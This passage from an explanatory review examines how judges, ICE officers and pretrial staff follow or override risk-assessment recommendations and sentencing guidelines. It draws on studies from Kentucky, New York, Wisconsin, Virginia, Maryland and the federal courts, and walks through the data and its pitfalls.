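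McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the penalty may come from institutions, such as through a malpractice suit or an audit, or from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If judges compare the outcome with what would have happened had they followed the advice, and weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the penalty P equals M. Regret can therefore produce the same behaviour as fear of blame, even if nobody else hears about the case.

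### Less cautious advice, or none

One of McLaughlin and Spiess's proposals is to make recommendations less conservative. If people are too afraid to defy a recommendation to detain, the algorithm should recommend detention less often. A designer who programs the algorithm to recommend the decision it would make on its own will generally choose the wrong cut-off.

Another proposal is to let the algorithm output "don't know" for cases in the middle range. The judge then learns that the case is borderline and can decide without a penalty.

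A simple example in the paper makes it possible to compare the two proposals. Every defendant has two numbers between 0 and 100, one visible only to the judge and the other only to the algorithm. All values are equally likely, and the defendant will cause trouble if the numbers add up to 100 or more. The algorithm sees its number and recommends release or detention. With the costs used above (D = 1 and M = 3), the model's formulas give these total costs to the public per 1,000 defendants:

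| Advice | No penalty | Penalty of 2 | Judge never defies "detain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | 375 | 375 |
| Release or detain, cut-off at 50 | 188 | 191 | 219 |
| Release or detain, best cut-off | 188 | 191 | 214 |
| Release, detain or "don't know", best cut-offs | 125 | 127 | 136 |

Moving the cut-off helps very little here. Even when the judge never defies a recommendation to detain, raising the cut-off from 50 to its best value of about 57 only reduces the cost from 219 to 214. Adding "don't know" helps much more, but mainly because three messages give the judge more information than two, and it reduces the cost by a third even without a penalty. These proportions are specific to an example in which the judge and the algorithm each know half of what matters.

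If the judge sees the algorithm's full risk score, a recommendation adds no information, and under the model, the designer should leave it out. But people may read a high score as advice to detain even if nobody says so. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest withholding scores in the middle range. This removes some information, which would harm a judge who wasn't afraid to depart from the advice, with no benefit in return. If the judge is afraid, withholding a small range of scores can do more good than harm, as long as the judge doesn't take a missing score as a warning.

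These proposals assume that the judge's costs were right to begin with. Suppose the public's costs are still 1 and 3, but a judge who fears scandal counts a bad release as 9. This judge releases people only up to a risk of 10%, although the public would accept up to 25%. If a recommendation to release protects the judge from enough blame to lower the 9 to 3, the judge's limit rises to 25%. Kentucky's legislature may have achieved something like this, if the state's judges had been too strict. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that when the designer and the decision-maker disagree about costs, a reluctance to depart from recommendations can improve decisions.

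### Immigration detention after 2017

An agency can also use recommendations to make people stricter. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help officers decide whether to detain someone during deportation proceedings. The officer responds to the tool's recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Until June 5, 2017, the tool could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE then stopped the tool from recommending release.

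Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, but officers were only slightly more likely to override it. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who did.

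Before the change, ICE officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Judges in criminal courts override advice to detain much more often. One would expect the pattern among ICE officers if departing from advice had bad consequences for them only when it meant releasing someone. But officers also have to persuade a supervisor to release someone against the tool's advice, so their reluctance may have little to do with blame for a mistake.

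Hausman's result is weaker evidence than Albright's about the effect of recommendations themselves. When ICE changed the tool's recommendations, it also changed the flight-risk scores and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. The data also lacked demographic information, so he could not test whether the change affected some groups more than others.

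The change to the tool was also part of a wider policy. The Department of Homeland Security said it removed the release recommendation to bring ICE into line with an executive order on border security and immigration enforcement (Defense One, 2018). In the New York area, officials had begun detaining more people before the tool changed. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) found that the override rate for people the tool rated a low risk to public safety rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. They argue that ICE treated these overrides as a fault in the tool and changed it to match what officials were already doing. Hausman compared decisions before and after June 5, so a gradual shift is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the policy that led officials to change the tool may also have affected how they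 responded to it.

Comparisons over longer periods can exaggerate the effect. In *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), a statement for a lawsuit, Hausman calculates that the New York office released about 16% of people before the change and under 2% after it. But his yearly figures show that releases had already fallen from 26% in 2014 to 6% in 2015, the year the tool stopped recommending bond. Most of the drop from 16% therefore came before June 2017. The later change is clearer among people the tool rated low risk for both flight and public safety, the main group to lose the release recommendation. The office released 42% of them in 2016 and 3% in 2018.

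## Departures from sentencing guidelines

Federal courts in the United States have used sentencing guidelines since 1987. They send their records to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which compares each sentence with the recommended range. This has produced a long and very large record of departures from a standard. The guidelines are rules written by the Commission, not a model trained on data, but the calculation is mechanical. An official adds up points and looks up the total in a table to find a range in months.

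### How a range is calculated

The table has 43 offence levels, which reflect the seriousness of the crime, and six categories of criminal history. Suppose a crime starts at level 22. Using a weapon adds 4 levels, and accepting responsibility, usually by pleading guilty, takes off 3, so the final level is 23. For a defendant with little or no criminal record, the range is 46 to 57 months. A probation officer does the calculation in a report on the defendant, and the judge settles any disputes about it, as Bennett (2014) explains in *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing*.

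Until the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005, judges had to sentence within the guideline range except in limited circumstances. The jury's findings allowed a sentence of up to 262 months for Freddie Booker, but the trial judge found further facts and imposed 360. The Court held that raising a sentence this way under binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made the guidelines advisory by striking out the provision that bound judges to them. Judges must still calculate the range correctly, then weigh it with the other factors in the sentencing statute, section 3553(a), such as the defendant's history and the need to protect the public.

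### Measuring the distance from a range

Suppose the judge sentences this defendant to 36 months. The table compares that with a sentence of 46 months, the lowest in the range.

| Measure | 36 months | 46 months |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the range? | Yes | No |
| Distance below the minimum (46) | 10 months (21.7%) | 0 |
| Distance below the midpoint (51.5) | 15.5 months (30.1%) | 5.5 months (10.7%) |

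Counting the sentences outside the range ignores how far outside they are, so 45 months and probation each count as one departure. The count also depends on the width of the range. If a commission widened this range to 36–67 months, the judge's 36 months would comply. Minnesota widened its ranges after a Supreme Court ruling on upward departures. Ostrom and colleagues, in a 2008 study of three states quoted in the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Judicial Discretion Lit Review*, expected this to lower the state's departure rate significantly. Michigan's ranges were very wide, so its courts could disagree a good deal without departing, and the same study found that courts in different parts of the state applied the ranges differently.

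The distance from the guideline minimum shows the size of a departure, but it treats all sentences within the range as equally good. Measuring from the midpoint captures differences within the range, but this assumes that the midpoint is the recommended sentence. If the range is 46 to 57 months, for example, a 46-month sentence counts as a departure of 5.5 months even though it complies with the guidelines.

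Whether departures are measured in months or percentages can also change which ones look larger. In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the most common kind of reduction averaged 30 months, or 43%, while the most common kind of increase averaged 19 months, or 67%, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. More than half of these increases came in immigration cases, where ranges are usually short, so a few extra months are a large percentage. The averages also depend on how the Commission treats extreme sentences. It counts probation as 0 months and any sentence above 470 months as 470, and it leaves life sentences out of these averages for increases.

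A judge who would have preferred 30 months may impose 46, the guideline minimum, to stay within the range. This disagreement isn't counted as a departure, but it may show up as a cluster of sentences at the minimum. Of the within-range sentences that the Commission examined for 2025, 31% were at the minimum and 13% at the maximum. In drug trafficking cases, 57% were at the minimum. Many of the judges who sentenced at the minimum might have gone lower without the guidelines, although some of the clustering could come from plea deals in which prosecutors agreed to recommend the minimum.

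Bargaining can also change the range. If the prosecutor agrees to leave out the weapon in the example, the offence level falls from 23 to 19 and the range becomes 30 to 37 months. A sentence of 36 months for the same conduct is then within the range, and none of the three measures would show the effect of the bargain.

Starr and Rehavi (2013) found that prosecutors' initial charging decisions explained at least half of a gap of about 10% between the sentences of Black and white defendants, mainly through charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence. Yang (2013) found that prosecutors changed how they used such charges after *Booker* gave judges more freedom. So a court may treat similar defendants differently even if every sentence is within the guideline range, and the range itself may depend on what prosecutors expect judges to do.

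### Guideline departures, variances and government requests

Until November 2025, federal judges had two legal grounds for sentencing outside the guideline range. A guideline departure relied on a reason in the Guidelines Manual, while a variance relied on the considerations in section 3553(a). The government could request either, and most often did so for defendants who had given "substantial assistance" against other suspects or had pleaded guilty quickly under an "early disposition" program, mostly in immigration cases.

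The legal route and the source of the request are separate questions. In fiscal 2025, judges sentenced within the range in 51.5% of 66,036 cases. This is how the others divide, as a share of all cases:

| Sentence | Guideline departure | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range, with the government's support | 15.6% | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| Below the range, without it | 1.4% | 17.2% | 18.6% |
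| Above the range | 0.4% | 4.4% | 4.8% |

Prosecutors had proposed or agreed to more than half of the reductions, so the reductions are not evidence that judges rejected the guidelines in nearly half of cases. A reduction for substantial assistance, which averaged 54 months, rewards the defendant for helping the authorities and needn't mean that the judge thinks the range too harsh for the crime. The 18.6% figure better indicates how often judges went lower on their own initiative or at the defence's request.

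The share of sentences within the guideline range also varied widely by court and type of crime. Judges in the Western District of Texas sentenced within the range in 76% of cases, and those in the Northern District of California did so in 12%. The share was 70% in immigration cases and 29% in drug trafficking cases. Immigration cases made up 38% of the total, and without them the national share would have been about 40%.

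### The amendment of November 2025

By 2025, judges seldom used guideline departures unless the government asked for one. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief*, courts had been moving from departures to variances for two decades, and the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Irizarry v. United States* sped up the change. As the National Law Review explains, *Irizarry* held that the rule requiring advance notice of a departure did not apply to variances.

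An amendment that took effect on November 1, 2025 removed most of the departure provisions in the sentencing guidelines manual. Judges used to calculate the guideline range, consider the manual's departures, and then turn to section 3553(a). They now skip the second step, but can still go outside the range for reasons that would once have supported a departure. The amendment kept the reduction for substantial assistance and made early disposition an adjustment that judges apply when calculating the range.

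The change to early disposition affects comparisons of adherence rates over time. Suppose the defendant in the example qualifies for a program that takes off 4 levels. The old rules kept the range at 46 to 57 months, so a 36-month sentence counted as a departure from the guidelines. Under the new rules, the range drops to 30 to 37 months, so the same sentence falls within the guidelines.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 59.1% for sentences within the guideline range from October 2025 to March 2026, up 7.6 percentage points from fiscal 2025. Early-disposition cases that now fall within the range account for 5.0 points of the increase. Immigration cases, whose sentences are usually within the range, grew from 38% to 41% of the total, which explains roughly another point. The remaining increase, less than two points, could reflect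 a real change in how judges sentence.

Researchers can no longer track guideline departures and variances separately, because the U.S. Sentencing Commission now reports sentences as within the range, above it, below it for substantial assistance, or below it for other reasons. The share of reductions that the government did not seek is easier to compare over time, if researchers combine the old departures and variances. That share fell from 18.6% in fiscal 2025 to 17.9% in the following six months.

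Even before the amendment, the share of sentences within the guideline range fell from 50.4% in 2020 to 41.9% in 2022, then rose to 51.5% in 2025. The guidelines were advisory throughout this period.

### Bennett's case for anchoring

Bennett, who had sentenced more than 4,000 people as a federal judge in Iowa, argues that the guidelines still determine so many sentences mainly because they anchor judges. The average sentence was 49 months both from 1996 to 2003 and from late 2007 to 2011, even though *Booker* had since allowed judges to go below the guideline ranges, which many of them had long complained were too harsh. Bennett blames the procedure, in which the judge learns the range early and then weighs everything else. He also draws on the loaded-dice experiment with German lawyers.

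The figures he cites come from the Sentencing Commission, and they look different if the comparison starts just before *Booker*:

| Period | Average guideline minimum | Average sentence | Reductions without government support |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1996 to April 2003 | 58 months | 49 months | 15.4% |
| From May 2003, under a stricter law on departures | 59 months | 53 months | 5.7% |
| January 2005 to December 2007, after *Booker* | 63 months | 54 months | 12.6% |
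| December 2007 to September 2011, after *Gall* | 59 months | 49 months | 17.4% |

(*Gall v. United States* told appeal courts to defer to trial judges who had reasons for going outside the range.)

Bennett compares the first row with the last and finds that reductions without government support rose by only two percentage points. They tripled between the second row and the last. The average sentence fell from 90% of the average guideline minimum to 83%. Starr and Rehavi also found that departures jumped immediately after *Booker*. Judges seem to have used their new freedom mostly to return to what they had been doing before 2003.

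Most sentences stayed close to the guidelines, but anchoring is only one possible reason. Judges may agree with the range in most cases, since they and the Commission are looking at the same crime and criminal record. Bennett would answer that judges have been openly dissatisfied with the guidelines. But a judge who objects strongly to the ranges for drug crimes can still agree with those for robbery.

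Habit may also explain why judges adhere to the guidelines, because judges in 2005 had spent up to 18 years applying them as binding rules. If habit were the main reason, adherence should have fallen as new judges replaced them. The share of sentences within the guideline range was 49% in 2016 and 51.5% in 2025, which suggests that habit is not the only reason, although changes in the mix of cases make this a weak test.

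Judges may also follow the range for reasons that involve no error. Lynch (2005) writes that judges most often ask how other judges have sentenced similar cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently can use the guidelines to find out.

Judges may also stay within the range to reduce the risk of an appeal. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, and some of them also require less explanation for such a sentence. Bennett quotes a federal appeal court's view that judges are more likely to stay within the range to avoid scrutiny. Staying within it may also protect a judge from public blame, as following a bail recommendation can. *Baseline Framing in Sentencing* (Isaacs, 2011) adds status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, which could keep judges near the range even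 if the number itself did not anchor their estimates.

Bennett's proposed remedy would help separate these explanations. The judge would read about the defendant and write down a tentative sentencing range before seeing the official one. Sentences should change if anchoring matters, but much less if judges are mainly worried about appeals, because the official range would have the same legal force as before.

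### Wrong worksheets in Maryland

The best way to tell whether judges are influenced by a recommendation or simply agree with it would be to give them random recommendations. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2011) uses something close to this in Maryland, where lawyers and probation agents sometimes made mistakes when filling in the guideline worksheets by hand.

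Maryland's guidelines have always been advisory. Judges there did not have to justify a sentence outside the recommended range, and no higher court reviewed any justification they gave, so fear of an appeal is an unlikely reason for following a wrong recommendation. More than half of all sentences fell outside the range.

Bushway and colleagues examined 17,052 sentences given from 2001 to 2004 to men aged 18 to 35 convicted on a single count. They recalculated each recommended range from the details on the worksheet, then had the paper originals checked to exclude typing errors made after sentencing. About 10% of the worksheets (1,714) were wrong. In 1,588 of these, someone had copied the wrong range from the table. The median error was 12 months when the recommendation was too high and about 11 months when it was too low.

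Suppose the midpoint of the correct range is 24 months, but the worksheet implies 36. A judge who agrees with the guidelines but ignores the worksheet should give the same sentence as in any other 24-month case. A longer sentence suggests that the mistake influenced the judge. Bushway and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of the correct recommendation separately from the effects of months added or left out by mistake, while adjusting for the defendant's age and race, the place and date, and whether there was a plea bargain. The table gives the change in the sentence, in days, for each month:

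| Offence | Correct month | Month added by mistake | Month left out by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | +11.8 | +6.1 | −6.7 |
| Violent | +21.5 | +12.6 | −21.7 |
| Property | +13.0 | +0.5 (not significant) | −2.1 (not significant) |

For violent offences, a worksheet that recommended a sentence 12 months too high added about five months to the actual sentence, and one that recommended a sentence 12 months too low shortened it by nearly nine. For drug offences, the same errors changed the sentence by about two and a half months. Dividing the change in the sentence by the size of the error gives a rough anchoring index of 0.2 for drug offences and 0.4 to 0.7 for violent ones, compared with about 0.5 in the loaded-dice experiment.

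In drug cases, a one-month error in the recommended sentence had about half as much effect on the actual sentence as a correct one-month difference. This may mean that half of the link between recommendations and sentences comes from the recommendations' influence, and the other half from judges and the guidelines responding to the same facts. But judges and lawyers probably noticed some of the mistakes. If so, correct worksheets have more influence than wrong ones, and influence accounts for more than half of the link.

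### Were the errors really accidents?

The method would fail if lawyers had agreed on a sentence first and then filled in the worksheet with a range to match. The "mistake" would then reflect the deal, and the worksheet would not have influenced the sentence. In drug cases, recommendations that were too high were indeed more common after plea bargains.

If the errors recorded deals, however, sentences should have followed them closely. In drug cases, sentences followed the errors only about half as closely as they followed correct recommendations. To check whether the method itself produced this difference, Bushway and colleagues randomly labelled 1,752 correct worksheets as wrong and split each recommendation at an arbitrary point into supposedly correct and erroneous months. Sentences responded to the falsely labelled months about as much as to the rest, so the weaker response to real errors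 does not appear to be an artefact.

For violent offences, judges fully followed recommendations that were too low, which is the result most consistent with a deal between the lawyers. But the effect was 13.9 days a month in plea-bargained cases alone, compared with 21.7 overall. The response must therefore have been stronger in cases without a plea bargain, where lawyers had less opportunity to agree on the guideline range.

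The plea-bargained cases also cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that judges in violent cases defer more to mistakes that favour the defendant. In the plea-bargained cases, mistakes in either direction had almost the same effect.

### Why property sentences did not respond

Bushway and colleagues suggest that judges relied less on the worksheet for types of crime they had more experience with. Many Maryland circuit judges had previously worked in lower courts, which handle large numbers of property crimes. Violent crimes were less familiar, and their worksheet was the most complicated, with 120 possible ranges compared with 48 for property crimes.

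This is plausible, but the support for it is mixed. Drug crimes were by far the most common in the sample, and drug sentences did respond. Judges in places that had seen more similar cases were also no less influenced by excessive drug recommendations. The property result is firmer for recommendations that were too high than for those that were too low. The estimate for low ones is compatible with anything from no effect to the full effect of a correct recommendation.

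The study shows that advisory numbers can change real sentences, which Bennett's comparison of averages cannot show. It doesn't show anchoring in the strict sense. The worksheets were right nine times out of ten, so giving them some weight could be sensible, particularly for a judge with little experience of the crime.

### What parole boards did later

A parole board may release someone early, so time served can be shorter than the sentence. The worksheet stays in the offender's file, so it could influence the board too. Bushway and colleagues had data on time served for 8,184 of the sentences. The sample leaves out many short jail terms, and 1,260 people were still in prison when the data ended, so the researchers allowed for their unfinished terms. They call their results on time served tentative.

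In drug cases in this sample, each month mistakenly added to the recommended sentence led to about 7 more days of sentence but only 3 more days in prison. The error had no further effect on time in prison once the researchers accounted for sentence length, so it seems to have influenced the parole board only through the judge's decision.

In violent cases, each month added to the worksheet's recommendation lengthened the sentence by about 17 days but had no detectable effect on time served. Parole boards may have corrected for sentences that looked out of line or relied on information the judge never had, such as the prisoner's behaviour and participation in programs. The estimates are too imprecise to tell which. A recommendation that was 12 months too high added almost seven months to the sentence, but probably no more than about six weeks to the time in prison.

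## Counting overrides of pretrial risk assessments

In Maryland, errors on the worksheets let researchers see how wrong recommendations changed sentences. Most bail studies have no comparable errors to examine, and instead use court records to count how often judges did what a risk assessment recommended.

A judge can agree with a tool in most cases even if the tool has no influence. Suppose a tool recommends release in 80% of cases, and a judge who never sees its output releases 80% of defendants at random. Both will choose release in 80% × 80% = 64% of cases and detention in 20% × 20% = 4%, so they will agree 68% of the time. A real judge who had never seen the tool's output would probably agree with it more often than that, because both take the defendant's criminal record into account.

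To measure a recommendation's influence, researchers have to compare decisions made with it to decisions made without it, but ordinary court records contain only the first kind.

### Release recommendations in New York City

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. Before the hearing, an agency scores each defendant from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to return to court. It then gives the judge and the lawyers one of three recommendations: to release the defendant on recognizance, not to do so, or to consider all options. Release on recognizance means the defendant goes home on a promise to return, with no bail or supervision. The count excludes the "consider all options" cases (4% of the total) because no decision can contradict that recommendation.

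The tool recommended release on recognizance in 88% of cases, and judges granted it in 63%. The table shows how this varied with the charge.

| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges granted release | Judges followed advice to release | Judges followed advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% | 75% |

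These rates depend on what counts as following the advice. When the tool recommended release in violent felony cases, judges granted it 30% of the time, ordered supervised release 29% of the time, and set bail or jailed the person without bail 41% of the time. Goh and colleagues count supervised release as a departure because it adds conditions the tool did not recommend. A researcher who cared only about whether judges set bail or ordered detention could count supervised release as compliance, which would raise the adherence rate from 30% to 59%.

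Judges were especially reluctant to release people in gun cases, where they followed 11% of release recommendations, compared with 48% in violent assault cases. Under New York law, judges must base bail on whether the person will come back to court, and can't detain someone for being dangerous. Goh and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people facing felony weapons charges are more likely than others to come back. Judges may be worrying about public safety anyway, or they may not know about the research.

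Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether judges considered the assessment at all. The 83% agreement rate for misdemeanours could therefore be a coincidence, and the 30% rate for violent felonies doesn't necessarily mean that judges rejected the advice.

### Overriding "release" and overriding "detain"

A judge who sets bail against a recommendation to release risks jailing someone unnecessarily, while one who releases someone against a recommendation to detain risks a missed court date or a new crime. A single override rate combines these two decisions. In New York it would mostly reflect the first, because the tool rarely recommends against release.

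Even separate rates for the two recommendations can mislead, because they depend partly on how often judges release defendants overall. In violent felony cases, judges released only 25% of defendants and followed 96% of recommendations against release. If they had chosen that 25% at random, they would still have followed 75% of the recommendations against release and 25% of the recommendations for it.

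Override counts can make a generally strict or lenient judge look obedient to the tool. Comparing release rates under the tool's two recommendations avoids this problem. Judges released 30% of violent felony defendants when the tool recommended release and 4% when it recommended against it, a difference of 26 percentage points. The difference was 40 points for nonviolent felonies and 58 for misdemeanours. These differences don't measure the tool's influence, because the judge's decision and the tool's recommendation depend on some of the same facts.

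Bronx judges followed 72% of release recommendations in nonviolent felony cases, compared with 58% in Brooklyn and around 40% in the other three boroughs. They also released 33% of the people the tool recommended against releasing, compared with 3 to 9% elsewhere. The 39-point difference between these two release rates is almost exactly the citywide figure, so Bronx judges seem to have been more lenient than their colleagues but no more influenced by the tool.

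### Different cases and different defendants

Adherence rates also depend on the mix of cases a court hears. Two courts could both follow release recommendations at New York's citywide rate for each charge and still have different overall rates. If 80% of one court's release recommendations are for misdemeanours and 20% are for violent felonies, its overall adherence rate will be 72%. If the other court's are split evenly between the two, its rate will be 57%.

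Splitting the figures by charge helps, but may not account for all the relevant differences between cases. Manhattan's judges had the lowest or second-lowest rate of following release recommendations for every level of charge. But people arraigned in Manhattan were also more likely to have previous convictions, pending cases and warrants. After adjusting for such differences, Goh and colleagues found that Staten Island's judges followed the recommendations least and Manhattan's were in the middle.

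Defendants with the same recommendation can also have different scores. In violent felony cases, judges followed 39% of release recommendations for people with the maximum score of 25, 29% for those with 23 or 24, and 17% for those with 19 to 22. Judges were therefore distinguishing between people with the same recommendation, either because they looked at the score or because they noticed the facts it was based on.

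The racial gaps raise a similar problem. The tool recommended release for nearly identical shares of Black, Hispanic and white people charged with violent felonies (78%, 78% and 77%). Judges followed the recommendation for 26% of the Black defendants, 32% of the Hispanic defendants and 43% of the white defendants. They set bail or ordered detention for 44%, 39% and 29% of these groups, respectively.

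The 17-point gap between Black and white defendants shrank to 9 points after adjustment for charge, criminal history, housing, borough and other factors. Goh and colleagues conclude that judges caused the gap by giving too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted. This seems to explain only part of the gap, because about half of it remained after the adjustment. The rest could be due to racial bias, or to facts missing from the data, which didn't include the exact charge. The half that the adjustment removes may still be harmful, because a judge who counts an old warrant a second time will be harsher on whichever group has more old warrants.

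### Differences between judges

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, RAND, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges' age, previous occupation and area helped to predict how often they followed the recommendations, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers had observed about the judges.

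Even identical judges will differ somewhat by chance in how often they follow recommendations. A judge who follows 55% of release recommendations in the long run could easily follow anywhere from 41% to 69% in a sample of 50 cases. A court that wants to rank its judges by adherence therefore needs many comparable cases for each of them.

Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate. This is partly true by definition, because the only way to follow a recommendation to release someone is to release them. (Rearrest rates were no different between the two groups' defendants, which suggests that many of the overrides were unnecessary.)

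Anwar and colleagues also found smaller racial disparities in detention where judges followed the recommendations more. In Kentucky, by contrast, Albright found that introducing recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same score, because some judges followed them more than others.

Both findings can be true. Suppose two judges each grant lenient bail to half of their low-risk defendants. The first judge, whose defendants are mostly white, starts following every recommendation. The second, whose defendants are mostly Black, ignores them all. A racial gap appears even though neither judge treats Black and white defendants differently. The gap would disappear if the second judge followed the recommendations too.

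### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The most direct way to measure a recommendation's influence is to show it to judges in some cases and not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on nine risk factors.

A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout gave the defendant's risk scores, the criminal history behind them, and a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment on a promise to return. Staff calculated the scores in every case, so the researchers also know how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge never saw.

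*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 people's first arrests in the study. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden from the judge and in 75.5% when it was visible. Showing the printout therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10).

If the judge had imposed cash bail just as often but at random, the judge and the tool would have agreed about 57% of the time. Of the 75.5% agreement rate, then, about 57 points could have arisen by chance, another 13 came from the judge and the tool reaching the same conclusion separately, and fewer than 6 came from giving the judge the printout.

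The counts can also be split by direction:

| Recommendation | Judge did the opposite without seeing it | Judge did the opposite after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |

The judge overrode nearly half of the visible recommendations for cash bail, but would have gone against even more of them without the printout. The estimated effect is about 8 percentage points for cash bail recommendations and 3 points for signature bonds. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, and only just, so it isn't clear that the printout had more influence in one direction than in the other.

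The printout made the judge more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, and these changes almost cancelled out. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the printout and 25.6% with it, so Imai and colleagues report little overall effect on decisions. Comparing only the averages would have missed the printout's influence on individual cases.

Imai and colleagues found hints that the effect differed between men and women. Among women, 79% received signature bonds without the printout and 84% with it. Among men, the share was 74% without it and 72% with it. These differences could be due to chance, especially since the study included only 400 women. The printout had no clear effect on racial differences.

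The trial measured the effect of the whole printout, including the criminal history, so some of the 5.6 points may have come from the facts in the printout rather than the recommendation. The judge may also have learned from the printouts what the tool tended to recommend and applied this in cases without a printout, which would make the measured influence too small. Imai and colleagues report evidence against such spillovers from one case to the next, though gradual learning would be harder to detect.

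Ben-Michael and colleagues found that agreeing with the tool more often did not make the judge measurably better at predicting who would miss court or commit a crime. Both papers use interim data from the trial's first year. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) has since summarized the final report, so the interim estimates should not be treated as final.

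### Risk assessment in Virginia's sentencing

In 2002, Virginia adopted a risk assessment tool to send fewer people to prison. It was meant to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them to a milder sentence. The tool covered drug, larceny and fraud offences for which the state's guidelines recommended prison or jail.

According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the diversion rate would have risen by up to 25% if judges had followed every recommendation. Instead it went from 34% to 33%. The share of offenders whom judges sent to prison or jail rose from 81% to 82%. (These figures overlap because a short jail term in place of prison counts as diversion.)

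Judges overrode 57% of the recommendations for diversion and 27% of the recommendations against it. The strictest judges diverted only about 20% of low-risk offenders, and the most lenient almost 70%. Some judges may have agreed that an offender should avoid jail but had no suitable program to send them to, in which case the override wasn't a disagreement about risk. But diversion rates were also low in many populous counties, so a lack of programs may not be the main reason.

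Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, find that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool, although the diversion rate stayed the same. Judges also departed from its recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had goals other than reducing risk. As in Dane County, a steady average can hide changes in individual cases. For example, if judges divert ten more people whom the tool rates as low risk and ten fewer of the others, the total stays the same.

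Recommendations can also influence judges who override most of them. In Kentucky, the median judge overrode about two-thirds of the recommendations for lenient bail, but Albright's estimates suggest that the recommendations still made lenient bail considerably more common.

### Comparing cases around a cut-off

Without a randomized trial, researchers can compare people whose scores fall just on either side of a cut-off, as in the Kentucky study. Suppose a tool recommends release for anyone with at least 16 points out of 25. If judges release 20% of people with 15 points and 28% of people with 16, the recommendation may explain most of the 8-percentage-point difference.

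The recommendation probably isn't responsible for the whole difference in release rates, because people with 16 points are also slightly safer than those just below the cut-off. Researchers can estimate the effect of this difference in risk from the release rates at other scores. If the release rate usually rises by 2 percentage points for each extra point on the scale, the recommendation accounts for the remaining 6. In practice, researchers fit a line to the release rates on each side of the cut-off and measure the jump between the two lines at the cut-off.

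The method requires that nothing else changes at the score where the recommendation changes. In Kentucky the risk label also changed at that score, so Albright needed cases from before the recommendations began. New York would allow a different check, because its tool sets a higher bar for recommending release in violent felony cases than in misdemeanour cases. If the recommendation causes a jump at the violent felony cut-off, people charged with misdemeanours should show no jump at that score.

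Even a clean comparison measures influence only in borderline cases. A recommendation might sway a judge who is undecided about a defendant with 16 points but make no difference for one with 25, whom the judge would have released anyway.

The comparison also fails if officials can move defendants across the cut-off. A pretrial officer interviewed for *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) said that when a defendant was close to the cut-off, the officer would go back and "play with" the answers on employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. The officer sometimes kept the new answers if they seemed legitimate. Defendants just above the cut-off might then differ from those just below it in ways that the score doesn't capture, such as how much the officer liked them. An unusually large number of defendants just on one side of the cut-off would be one warning sign.

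### Overrides before the hearing

Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. She found that pretrial officers, who calculate the scores and write reports for the court, often override the tool before the judge sees its recommendation.

Some of this comes from vague rules. In one Virginia agency, an officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague required 30. A defendant who worked 25 hours could get a different score depending on which officer did the interview.

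Officers can also override the recommendation formally, by entering their own and explaining it in writing. Virginia tells them not to do this for more than 15% of recommendations. Some avoid the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in the report, which may persuade the judge to override it instead.

Several officers overrode the tool because they thought people addicted to drugs were safer in jail, although the tool predicts missed court dates and rearrest, not overdoses. Others were afraid of blame. One recommended against bond for people accused of rape, whatever the tool recommended, and preferred to leave any decision to release them to the judge.

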